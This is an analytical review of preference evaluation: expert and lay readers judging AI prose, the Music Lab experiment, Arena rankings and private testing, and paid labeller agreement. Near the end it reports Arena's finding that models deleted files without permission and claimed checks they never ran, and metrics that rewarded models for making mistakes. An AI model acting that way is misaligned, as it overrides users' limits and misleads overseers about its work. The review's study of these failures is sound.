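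The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage, with odds ratios in brackets. The percentages for the prompted models are averages across the three models.

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 27% (0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Quality, fine-tuned model | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Style, prompted models | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Style, fine-tuned model | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

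With prompted models, trained and general readers preferred different texts on quality. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI text, though general readers still did so by a wider margin.

The odds ratios make readers' preferences look stronger than the percentages do. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. General readers chose the prompted AI passage for quality 57.4% of the time, so the odds were 1.35 for the AI passage and 0.74 for the human one, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.82. Similarly, Chakrabarty and colleagues describe trained readers as having a six- to eight-fold preference for human text, but on quality these readers chose the human passage 73% of the time, less than three times as often as the AI one.

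All the models date from 2024, so the percentages are a poor guide to how well current models write, though they are better evidence about readers. The fine-tuning result rests on only 30 AI passages, and the AI's share of quality votes ranged from 49% for the imitations of Kazuo Ishiguro to 93% for those of Cheryl Strayed. The researchers had GPT-4o correct grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned passages, which may have made them more appealing to readers who value fluency.

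### Weak agreement and a clear majority

When judging the quality of the prompted passages, trained readers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.41, and general readers at 0.08. Given how often each group chose the AI text, this means two trained readers of the same pair agreed about 77% of the time, and two general readers about 55%.

Yet the general readers' overall preference was clear. They made 2,850 judgments, and the 95% confidence interval for their preference runs from about 55% to 59%.

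Trained readers chose the fine-tuned model's passages 58% of the time, almost the same share as the general readers gave the prompted models. But the trained readers' kappa was 0.67, so two of them agreed on about 84% of pairs. They had definite opinions about which pairs the AI won and which it lost, while the general readers had a mild preference for the AI that varied much less from pair to pair.

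Pooling can make even the general readers' judgments of particular pairs fairly stable. If we treat kappa as the correlation between two readers, the formula for panels of wine judges gives 19 general readers a reliability of about 0.62, close to the 0.68 for three trained readers. A developer could therefore replace three expensive trained readers with 19 cheaper general readers and get nearly as repeatable results.

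They might still be different results. Trained readers chose Claude's passages 43% of the time and those of GPT-4o and Gemini only 19% of the time. General readers chose GPT-4o's 62% of the time, Claude's 60% and Gemini's 50%. Someone picking a model for its prose would clearly choose Claude on the trained readers' votes, but could not separate it from GPT-4o on the general readers' votes. (The models faced different human passages, so the comparison is rough.)

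Polling more general readers would not close this gap, because averaging does not remove a bias they share. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a *New York Times* quiz in which more than 86,000 readers compared human and AI passages, and 54% preferred the AI text. If those votes were independent, the margin of error would be about a third of a percentage point, but trained readers might still have chosen differently.

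### One experiment, two papers

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that expert judges preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the models were prompted, and AI writing in 62% of cases after fine-tuning. These results come from the same experiment as those in the table, not from a replication. The paper describes the same 50 authors, the same 28 writers judging one another's work, and the same 150 and 90 pairs, and it gives the same expert kappas and ethics approval number. Its percentages differ from the table's because Chakrabarty and Dhillon count the majority verdict on each pair instead of individual choices.

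This paper used 131 general readers, with five judging each pair. They may be among the 516, since the other paper mentions an earlier analysis with a smaller general sample, so it is safest to count the two papers as one experiment.

The larger sample changed one conclusion. With 131 general readers, the difference between experts and general readers after fine-tuning was not statistically significant (62% of majority verdicts on quality favoured the AI among experts, and 69% among general readers). With 516 general readers, the difference was significant, so fine-tuning narrowed the gap but did not close it.

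The second paper also analyzes the reasons readers gave. Lay judges often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easier to follow. They described emotional impact in general terms, such as "moving" or "powerful". Experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words compared with 79 for lay judges, and more often quoted a line and explained what it did. They discussed the narrator's point of view, the characters' motives and the imagery.

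Experts and lay judges sometimes judged the same feature in opposite ways. One pair of passages imitated the American novelist Tony Tulathimutte. An expert praised the AI passage for its idiosyncratic voice, which let the character's own humour come through. A lay judge found the passage hard to grasp, had to reread it, and preferred the simple language of the human version. Another lay judge asked, "Why are the sentences so unbearably long" about an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who is known for very long sentences.

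### Surface-focused and holistic readers

According to *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025), Porter and Machery (2024) found that ordinary readers often preferred AI poems even to work by canonical authors such as Shakespeare. Few writers have passed Hume's test of time as convincingly as Shakespeare, so by that criterion these readers chose badly. But his English is four centuries old, and a reader can prefer a poem they understand at once without judging which is the greater work. The judges were all ordinary readers, so the result also doesn't show whether trained readers would have chosen differently.

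Marco and colleagues asked why such studies conflict, since literary experts in other experiments strongly preferred human writing. They combined five sets of existing ratings, covering 1,471 stories and 101 readers. Their method had four steps:

1. They measured 17 features of each story, such as sentence length, range of vocabulary, variety of topics and changes in emotional tone.
2. For each reader, they formed pairs of stories that the reader had rated differently.
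3. They trained a separate statistical model for each reader to predict the preferred story from the differences in features, and recorded which features the model relied on most.
4. They sorted the readers into two groups according to those features, without telling the sorting program who was an expert.

Marco and colleagues call the mostly lay group surface-focused readers and the mostly expert group holistic readers. The models of surface-focused readers relied more on sentence structure, vocabulary and readability, while those of holistic readers relied more on variety of topics, sentence rhythm, rhetorical variety and changes in sentiment. Literature students fell into both groups.

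The ratings are hard to compare because each set came from only one kind of reader, and different readers judged different stories. The table shows four of the five sets.

| Readers | Human writers | AI models | Preferred AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Average writers | A small fine-tuned model | 58% |
| 10 literature students | Writing students | 12 language models | 23% |
| 6 critics | The novelist Patricio Pron | GPT-4 | 13% |
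| 7 critics and writers | Authors in *The New Yorker* | GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 | 2% |

The more expert readers also read work by more expert human writers. The weakest AI model did best, probably in part because it was compared with the weakest human writers. If the business students had read stories from *The New Yorker*, they might have preferred those too.

The choice of stories could also produce the two profiles. Suppose critics prefer Pron because his plots are original, and his synopses also happen to vary more in emotional tone than GPT-4's. A statistical model with no measure of plot can then predict the critics' choices from emotional tone, and critics will appear to care about tone. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their models show associations, not causes, and that identifying causes would require experiments that change one feature at a time.

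The AI synopses that the business students tended to prefer had longer sentences and more complex grammar than the human ones, although they scored as easier to read on a formula based on syllable counts. So surface-focused readers don't simply like plain prose. The lay judge who complained about Wallace's sentences may have objected to how hard they were to follow rather than to their length.

Marco and colleagues conclude that the idea of a universal standard of good writing may be an oversimplification. Their results fit that view but are only weak evidence for it, because untrained readers might give the wrong weight to the features that matter even if a universal standard existed.

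### Missing quality or valuing something else

Lay readers may disagree with trained readers because they miss quality that trained readers can see, in which case their votes are a faulty measure of quality. Or they may see much the same things but value ease and clarity more than originality, in which case their votes accurately measure a different taste.

The votes on style are the best evidence that lay readers miss something. Readers don't have to like an author's voice to judge which imitation is closer to it, so taste should matter less than it does in judging quality. Trained readers picked the human imitation over the prompted models' 71% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. General readers split almost evenly and had a kappa of 0.10, so most of them seem not to have noticed what the trained readers agreed on. General readers did notice some differences in style, though, since they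 gave 80% of their votes to the fine-tuned passages, compared with 74% for trained readers. They may be able to recognize a close imitation but not to tell which of two loose ones is closer.

Clichés may be one thing untrained readers miss. Readers recognize a cliché only if they have read the phrase many times before, which takes what Hume called practice and comparison. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that trained readers tended to reject passages that AI-detection software scored as machine-written, and that cliché density accounted for about 16% of this effect. The detector flagged 97% of the prompted AI passages and none of the human ones, so rejecting high-scoring passages was nearly the same as preferring human writing. The cliché result is more informative, but it leaves most of the trained readers' preference unexplained.

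But what general readers missed cannot fully explain their judgments of quality. Readers who noticed no difference between the passages would split evenly, yet general readers preferred the AI text 57% of the time. Their own explanations suggest that they preferred it because it was easier to read.

The wording of the question may have encouraged this. Chakrabarty and colleagues told both groups to consider coherence (how well ideas flow together), fluency (how natural and smooth the writing is) and effectiveness (how well it achieves its goals). The first two favor smooth prose, and none of the three covers originality. A general reader who chose the smoother passage was arguably following the instructions more closely than a trained reader who chose the stranger one.

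Some trained readers later thought that smoothness had influenced them too. Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the writers a few weeks later and told them which of their preferred passages were by an AI. One said she had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen what was easier over what was more unusual. That may have been her reason, or she may have been looking for an explanation that made an embarrassing choice easier to accept.

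The trained readers are also an imperfect standard. Their agreement might reflect a house style, because they attended similar programmes and the same 28 people wrote the human passages. One of the interviewed writers compared the uniformity of AI prose to that of American creative-writing programmes. But the trained readers stopped preferring their colleagues' work after fine-tuning, which suggests that loyalty to a house style was not the main reason for their choices.

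The groups also differed in pay as well as training. Trained readers earned $7.50 for each quality comparison, whereas general readers earned about $15 an hour, or roughly $1 for four minutes' work. Most people need nearly four minutes to read two 450-word passages, but the only time limit Chakrabarty and colleagues set was to exclude participants who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison. They also screened the written explanations, but a general reader could have skimmed both passages and still written something plausible. Skimming would favour text that is easy to follow, so differences in effort may explain some of the gap.

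My reading of this evidence would be too neat if it picked one explanation.

The votes on style and quality suggest that many general readers both failed to notice clichés and preferred passages that were easy to follow.

### Experiments that could separate the explanations

General readers' low agreement (a kappa of 0.08) could mean that each reader chooses erratically, or that each has a steady taste that differs from other people's. The simplest way to find out would be to show them the same pairs again a week later. Erratic readers would often reverse their choices, while readers with steady tastes would repeat them, like the violinists who ranked the same eight violins consistently but disagreed with one another.

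Researchers could also ask general readers which passage they prefer and which one creative-writing students would choose. A reader who correctly predicts the students' choice but prefers the other passage has noticed the difference and values something else, while one who predicts no better than chance has probably not noticed the difference.

A more direct test would be to replace five fresh phrases in a good passage with clichés, then ask readers to compare the two versions and mark any phrase that sounds worn out. The marks would show whether readers who like the clichéd version didn't notice the clichés or noticed them and didn't mind.

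Having general readers read both passages three times, with no teaching in between, would test how much their choices depend on first impressions. If they moved towards the trained readers' choices, they probably missed something they care about on the first reading. Such a shift would fit the experiment in which students liked Thomas Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly. If their choices stayed the same, it would become more likely that the two groups value different things, although untrained readers may be unable to notice some qualities however often they reread.

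The effect of training is harder to interpret. Suppose researchers assigned people at random to a year of creative-writing classes and found that they came to prefer the human passages. The classes might have taught them to notice quality, or to share their teachers' taste. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment at several schools with different ideas of good prose. If students of experimental fiction, journalism and crime writing all came to prefer the same passages, they would probably be learning to notice quality, but if each group came to prefer its own teachers' favourites, the classes would mostly be passing on a taste.

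## Whether voters judge independently: song downloads and public AI rankings

The readers who compared human and AI prose didn't know what anyone else had picked. People choosing songs or novels usually see charts, play counts and star ratings, and some copy what others chose.

If listeners copy each other closely enough, the result can be arbitrary. Suppose two equally appealing songs start with one download each, and each new listener picks a song with probability equal to its share of downloads so far. After many listeners, a song's share is equally likely to be anything between 0% and 100%, and adding more listeners doesn't narrow that range. If 700 listeners chose without seeing the counts, each song would get between 46% and 54% of the downloads 95% of the time.

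### Eight histories of the same 48 songs

Real listeners don't copy that blindly. To find out how much they do copy, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, built a website called Music Lab, where visitors could hear 48 songs and download them for free. The songs came from a random sample of little-known bands, and neither a student radio DJ nor a music editor recognised any of them. Most of the 14,341 participants came from a website popular with American teenagers. The experiment worked like this:

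1. The site assigned each visitor at random to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds".
2. Everyone saw the names of the bands and songs. Visitors in a world also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song.
3. Visitors played any songs they liked, rated them from one to five stars, and decided whether to download them.
4. Every count started at zero, and each world's counts grew separately.

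The eight worlds let the researchers repeat the same process eight times. A song that succeeds because it is good should succeed in every world.

Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment twice, with about 700 people in each world and 1,400 in the independent group each time. In the first run, each visitor saw the songs in a random order. In the second, visitors in the worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top.

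Showing listeners the download counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular songs less so. Salganik and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same number of downloads and close to 1 when a single song has nearly all of them. The coefficient was higher in all eight worlds than in the independent group in both runs, and it was higher in the second run than in the first.

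Success also became harder to predict. A song's share of downloads differed more between two worlds than between two random halves of the independent group. Each half had about as many people as a world, so chance alone doesn't explain the difference.

The researchers measured a song's appeal by its downloads in the independent group. On average, more appealing songs did better in the worlds. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the rest could finish almost anywhere. Watts later gave the example of "Lockdown" by 52metro, which came 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

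No expert judged these songs, so the experiment doesn't test whether teenagers recognise good music. It shows that visible counts can distort the measurement of what teenagers like, which a crowd should be able to report accurately. Half of the visitors played no more than one song, so the counts may mostly have changed which songs people chose to try, before they had heard them.

The difference between the two runs is weaker evidence than the differences within each run. The second run made the counts more prominent but also changed the layout, and a song at the top of a column may get more plays even from people who ignore the counts. The participants differed too, with 36% women in the first run and 74% in the second. But a later repeat with 2,930 people from a different pool gave similar results overall.

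### When other people's answers help

In 2011 Jan Lorenz and colleagues tested how social influence affects answers to questions with a correct answer. They asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate figures such as the number of assaults recorded in Switzerland in a year, five times each. Some students saw other people's estimates between rounds. These students' estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but their average hardly became more accurate.

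In the earlier example, two people guess 40 and 70 when the truth is 50. If they hear each other's guesses and move to 50 and 60, their average is still 55, so losing diversity has not made the crowd less accurate. But an observer who sees guesses of 50 and 60 will be more confident in 55 than one who sees 40 and 70, without good reason. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* warns of the same problem in biased crowds, where people can come to agree on a value far from the truth.

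Influence improves the average if the people who know more change their minds less. Suppose the correct answer is 50. If someone who guessed 40 moves to 45, and someone who guessed 70 moves to 55, the average improves from 55 to 50. Joshua Becker and colleagues found this pattern in a 2017 experiment with 1,360 people. In networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average became more accurate over three rounds, because people with accurate first guesses revised them less. When one person was connected to everyone else, the average moved towards that person's guess, whether it was good or bad.

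Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect of social influence depends on how the first guesses are distributed as well as on the shape of the network. For instance, if a few wild guesses have pulled the average far from the truth, the crowd would probably do better by moving towards one ordinary person's guess.

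These findings are somewhat reassuring about crowds that estimate quantities, but less so about crowds that judge songs. In Music Lab, everyone in a world saw the same running download total instead of exchanging views with a few contacts, and the first visitors shaped that total for everyone who came later. It is also unclear who would count as a better-informed listener when the question is which song people like.

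A single early vote can have a lasting effect. In 2013 Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor reported an experiment on a news site where readers vote comments up or down. They randomly chose some of about 100,000 new comments and gave each a single fake vote. A fake up-vote made the first reader 32% more likely to vote the comment up, and it raised the final score by 25% on average. Later readers cancelled out the fake down-votes, but thousands of real readers did not remove the shared bias in favour of comments that had started with a fake up-vote.

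The simplest way to prevent this is to hide other people's votes until each person has voted.

### Blind votes on AI answers

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, ranks AI models by public vote and hides their names during voting. A visitor types any prompt, two models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to the votes and scales the scores so that a gap of 400 points means odds of ten to one. A model with a 17-point lead over another would win about 52% of the votes between them. Arena began in 2023 as an academic project. In June 2026 it reported more than 10 million monthly users, 82 million votes and annualized revenue of $100 million.

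LMArena defended lay votes by arguing that human preference is a critical part of evaluating systems meant for people. But visitors, like Aristotle's dinner guest, can judge only some qualities. They know whether an answer was clear and pleasant to read, but may not know whether it was true.

Blind voting removes the influence that Music Lab studied, because voters don't see who wrote an answer or how anyone else voted on it. Arena shows the leading models more often than others, but this doesn't help them the way being at the top of a chart helps a song. A model's score depends on how often it wins and against which models, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* explains that the calculation adjusts for how often each model appears.

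The votes can still share errors for other reasons. Voters are self-selected, can vote many times, and choose their own prompts, which include requests for poems and film recommendations. Arena's ranking therefore reflects what these voters prefer on the questions they ask.

Some votes don't come from honest visitors. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) used 10,000 examples that Arena had flagged as the work of bots or people trying to manipulate the results.

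Arena also has a set misleadingly named "Expert". Driss and colleagues, some of whom work at Arena, describe it as votes on sophisticated prompts from specialised fields. The prompts are selected for difficulty, but the voters' training isn't checked, so a hard question about inheritance tax may come from a tax lawyer or from someone who has inherited a house. The set therefore cannot show how experts would rank the models, and a ranking can change when the group of raters changes.

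### Correcting for length and position

Voters may share a liking for long answers with headings and bullet points. Arena tries to remove this by adding a term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B + β × d))

Here d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and β measures how much voters favour length. Arena estimates β from the votes along with the models' scores, and it can add similar terms for headings, lists and bold text. Suppose two models are equally good but the one with the longer answer wins 62% of the time. Without the β × d term, the formula gives that model a score 0.5 higher, whereas including the term allows the scores to be equal, with β × d being 0.5.

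The method only works if answers vary in length. If one model always wrote exactly 200 words more than every other, no one could tell from the votes whether people liked the model or the extra words.

Deciding what counts as a bias is harder. Long answers may win because they look thorough or because they are thorough, and in the second case correcting for length unfairly lowers a model's score. Screen position is a clearer case, because appearing on the left cannot make an answer better. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in March 2026 Arena began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same company as the one they had just been talking to. Arena added a term to correct for each bias.

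### Testing many versions in private

Companies can still tailor a model to win votes from people who don't know which model they are reading. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of Llama 4 in Arena's ranking that differed from the one it released to the public. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes Arena as saying Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the public version as a separate entry.

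In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied records of 2 million comparisons covering 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased versions on Arena shortly before releasing Llama 4. They argue that a company has an unfair advantage if it can test many versions and publish only the best score.

Some of the advantage is luck. If a company tests 27 identical models and each score has a random error of about 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Both the error and this gain shrink as votes accumulate. In its reply, Arena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which implies a random error of about 5 points per score. Arena also said that the gain disappears as new visitors vote.

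It disappears faster when more new votes come in. Arena promised to mark the scores of heavily tested models as provisional until they had 2,000 votes cast after release. If Arena pooled those votes with 3,000 cast before release, about 7 of the 11 points would remain when it removed the provisional label.

Singh and colleagues measured the effect of chance directly by submitting the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap and that such a gap is ordinary noise. That is correct, but it also means the order of the four models in between was not reliable.

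They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. This gap is a little larger than chance would usually produce, so one version probably did appeal more to Arena's voters, an advantage that more votes would not remove.

Whether such an advantage is unfair depends on what the ranking is for. Arena says a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is a fair answer if the goal is to please people like Arena's visitors. Singh and colleagues worry that companies are learning to suit Arena without making better models, and a high score alone would not show which had happened.

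The size of the effect is also disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing, but report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. A technical rebuttal, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objects that the simulation drew scores from a bell curve whose width the researchers had chosen, and that this choice determined the result.

The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues say that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many versions, and that they found no academic lab doing so. Arena replies that its policy had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could use it. Even a public policy can benefit large companies most, because they have more versions to test.

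Testing on Arena also gives developers prompts to learn from. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of Arena's data, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received 30% combined. When they trained a model on data that was 70% from Arena, its win rate on the ArenaHard test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show that the model would do as well with human voters.

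Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on Arena, and they began the study after noticing that Arena showed a Cohere model less often than rival models. Arena depends on the companies it ranks to supply models.

Arena's first response stressed that it publishes a score only for the version a company releases. Willison was disappointed and pointed out that this is how cherry-picking works, since the low scores of the other versions stay secret. Arena's current rules still let companies test several versions and withdraw them, but a company that wants a score before a model's public launch must confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

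### Two votes out of 57,477

When the leaders' scores are close, very few votes can decide which model comes first. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* *Rankings*, looked for small sets of votes whose removal would change the winner. Checking every possible set would take far too long, so they used a shortcut:

1. They estimated how much each vote contributed to the gap between two closely ranked models.
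2. They removed the votes that contributed most.
3. They recalculated the whole ranking without those votes to see whether the order had changed.

The last step means that every change they report is real, although the shortcut can miss some.

In a Chatbot Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two votes swapped the first- and second-place models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the same version of GPT-4 had lost to the models ranked 43rd and 45th. Unexpected results move a Bradley–Terry score the most. If a model has a 90% chance of winning, a loss lowers its score about nine times as much as a win raises it.

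The table shows how many results Huang and colleagues had to remove to change the leader in several datasets.

| Dataset | Judges | Results removed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Public | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | None | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena | AI models | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| MT-Bench | AI models | 40 of 2,400 | 1.67% |
| MT-Bench | Human experts | 92 of 3,355 | 2.74% |

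These figures reflect how close the leaders were as well as how fragile the rankings are. Removing 17 basketball games changes the top team, but that doesn't mean the scores were wrong. The top two teams had very similar records, and the two versions of GPT-4 were also almost tied.

MT-Bench is a set of 80 carefully written questions, and Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert raters help make its ranking more stable. The table only weakly supports this. When AI judged both, MT-Bench still needed about 90 times the share of removals that Chatbot Arena did, so most of the difference must come from something else. MT-Bench compared only six models, and a wide gap between the top two would explain much of its stability.

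Removing the votes that most affect the ranking is also a severe test. When Huang and colleagues removed a random 1% of the Chatbot Arena votes, or about 575, the same model stayed on top in 77 of 100 trials. In the other datasets in the table, the top model stayed the same in every trial.

Arena also publishes a ranking in which models share a place if their margins of error overlap. This ranking was harder to change, but removing 29 votes still changed which models were in first place. Someone choosing between the top two models should treat them as tied. The votes are much better evidence that visitors prefer either one to the model in 43rd place.

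### Automatic scores and records of behaviour

Collecting enough votes takes days, so in July 2026 Arena introduced AutoEval, which scores a new model before people have voted on it. Arena takes real prompts and answers from recent comparisons and has the new model respond to the same prompts. A reward model trained on millions of past votes estimates how likely voters are to prefer each new answer. Arena combines these estimates with human votes on other models to produce a score.

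Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026, which the reward model had not seen in training. AutoEval's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from human votes. When two models were more than 10 points apart, AutoEval picked the higher-scoring one more than 90% of the time. It cannot reliably separate models within 5 points of each other, but Arena says human votes can't either.

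This is good evidence that AutoEval predicts votes, but not that the votes are right, because a reward model that had learned the voters' shared biases would pass the same test. Arena has separately launched a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference, which would be unnecessary if voters reliably noticed errors.

In June 2026, Arena also opened Agent Arena, which measures what happens when people give models longer jobs, such as editing files or writing software. It uses signs such as whether people download the files a model made, ask the model to try again or express disapproval. Some of these signs still depend on the user's opinion, but a person who downloads a file has at least decided that it might be useful.

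Other measures track failures that users may not notice. In October 2026 Arena published an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 real sessions. Arena reports cases of models deleting files without permission and claiming to have done checks that they hadn't. A voter who sees only a confident final message can't tell that the checks didn't happen.

Measures of behaviour can also reward the wrong thing. Agent Arena's original steerability score counted how often a model fixed a mistake after a user pointed it out. According to Arena, models that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, while models that were right the first time earned none. Arena changed the formula in September 2026. Two weeks later it changed another score, which measured how quickly models recovered from failed commands and gave no credit to models whose commands never failed.

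## How consistent paid preference labels are

A company that buys preference labels can choose its raters, tell them what to look for and check their work. This control might make paid labels more consistent than public votes on Arena, which can't choose its voters.

### How companies make a preference dataset

The company first needs prompts. For InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, OpenAI took most of them from customers trying an earlier version on its website. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that they used at most 200 prompts from any one user.

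A model then writes two or more answers to each prompt. In his textbook chapter *Preference Data*, Lambert recommends using the model being trained or a closely related one, because different models have different tendencies. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs, but these are not independent judgments, because misreading one answer can distort the preferences in all eight pairs that include it.

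Some companies give raters much more guidance than others. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions and answered raters' questions in a shared chat room. Anthropic told raters that lying isn't helpful, but mostly let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

Companies also screen raters. OpenAI selected about 40 contractors who did well on a test of how well they could spot harmful outputs and how sensitive they were to different groups' preferences. Anthropic assessed its most prolific workers by how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the model were, guessing that people who write well also judge well. Roughly 20 people produced about 80% of Anthropic's data, so a large dataset can come from very few annotators.

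To catch careless work, a company can include pairs with a known answer and drop raters who get too many wrong. It can also show a rater the same pair twice, or have several people label each pair and use the majority label.

According to Lambert, a small contract for preference labels costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers expect to throw out more of the early batches, while the raters are still learning what the buyers want.

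Some developers now use human labels mainly to guide AI labellers. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people check a small set of pairs, then gave AI models similar human-labelled pairs as examples for labelling new ones. Reward models trained on these labels helped select more pairs, bringing the total to 26 million. The human raters could consult search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final decision themselves. If the raters shared a bias, this process could spread it to millions of labels.

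### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

A majority vote gives a careless rater as much weight as a careful one. In 1979 A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates how accurate each rater is, even when nobody knows the right answers. A simple version works like this:

1. Take the majority verdict on each pair as a first guess at the right answer.
2. Score each rater by how often they match these guesses.
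3. Use the scores to calculate the probability that each answer is right, so that better raters count for more.
4. Score the raters again using those probabilities, and repeat steps 3 and 4 until the figures stop changing.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat label 100 pairs, and either answer in a pair is equally likely to be the better one.

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 |
| Ann disagrees with the other two | 13 |
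| Ben disagrees with the other two | 21 |
| Cat disagrees with the other two | 21 |

Ann matches the majority on 87 pairs, and Ben and Cat on 79 each. With these scores, when Ann disagrees with the other two, their answer has a 68% chance of being right, so the method still chooses it. After many repetitions, however, the accuracy estimates settle at 90% for Ann and 70% for each of the others. The chance that Ann is right and the other two are wrong is then 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081, and the chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.049. Ann's answer now has a 62% chance of being right (0.081 / 0.130), so the method chooses it on all 13 pairs where she disagrees with the majority. If the estimates are correct, this raises the share of right verdicts from about 87% to 90%.

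The evidence for Ann's accuracy is that Ben and Cat each agree with her on 66 pairs, but with each other on only 58. If the raters make their mistakes independently, the one whom the others agree with most is probably the best. (The full method also estimates separate error rates for different right answers, since a rater might recognise harmful answers well and harmless ones badly.)

### When most raters share a mistake

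The Dawid–Skene method fails when raters' mistakes are not independent. Suppose Ann checks the facts and is right on all 100 pairs, while Ben and Cat nearly always choose the longer answer. Ben and Cat agree with each other on 90 pairs, and each agrees with Ann on 60.

| Rater | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100% | 61% |
| Ben | 60% | 95% |
| Cat | 60% | 95% |

Ann disagrees with both other raters on 35 pairs, and for each pair the method puts the probability that she is wrong above 99%. It infers accuracy from agreement, so raters who share a bias look accurate.

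Pairs with known answers can expose the problem only if the right answer is sometimes the shorter one. If the planted pairs compare a sensible paragraph with a line of gibberish, the right answer is also the longer one, and Ben and Cat will pass.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, use the same family of statistical methods to find careless raters among ordinary chatbot users, who sometimes see two answers and click on one. They propose taking the two answers from different models, one of them stronger. In their model, the chance that a user picks the stronger model's answer is

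1/2 + η × (μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.7, a fully attentive user picks it 70% of the time, and someone clicking at random picks it 50%.

The clicks alone can't identify both η and μ. A user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive (η = 1) with μ = 0.6, or barely attentive (η = 0.2) with μ = 1. Cai and Li therefore suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen pairs to estimate μ. But a careful user who prefers the weaker model's answers, perhaps because they are shorter, would still look inattentive.

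### How often raters agree

Even the people who design a labelling task often disagree about the labels. When Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues chose the best of four texts for *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. They agreed with their paid raters on 46% of summaries. In Stiennon and colleagues' *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), raters compared two summaries at a time and agreed on 72% of pairs.

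Later figures come from datasets with different purposes. *RMB* (2024) is a test for reward models, labelled by students, and *HREF* (2024) is a test of how well models follow instructions, with raters who had university degrees. *TaP* (2025) describes a way to generate preference data automatically, and its developers checked the results against human labels on 300 examples. The table converts each figure to kappa on the assumption that raters would agree half the time by chance.

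| Dataset | Who agreed with whom | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Paid raters with one another | 72% | 0.44 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Screened raters with one another | 73% | 0.45 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Unscreened raters with one another | 77% | 0.55 |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Paid raters with researchers | 63% | 0.26 |
| *RMB*, helpfulness | Students with one another | 70% | 0.40 |
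| *RMB*, harmlessness | Students with one another | 86% | 0.72 |
| *HREF* | Each rater with the other three | 67% | 0.34 |
| *TaP* | Human raters with one another | Nearly 80% | 0.60 |

Some pairs are much harder to judge than others, so these figures don't show which company had the best raters. Within *HREF*, agreement ranged from 60% to 74% depending on the type of task. Stiennon and colleagues found a range of about 65% to 85%, depending on the rater and the difficulty of the comparison.

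It's unclear how much screening helps. OpenAI's unscreened raters agreed with one another slightly more often than its screened ones. Stiennon and colleagues found that leaving out workers with poor agreement did not help.

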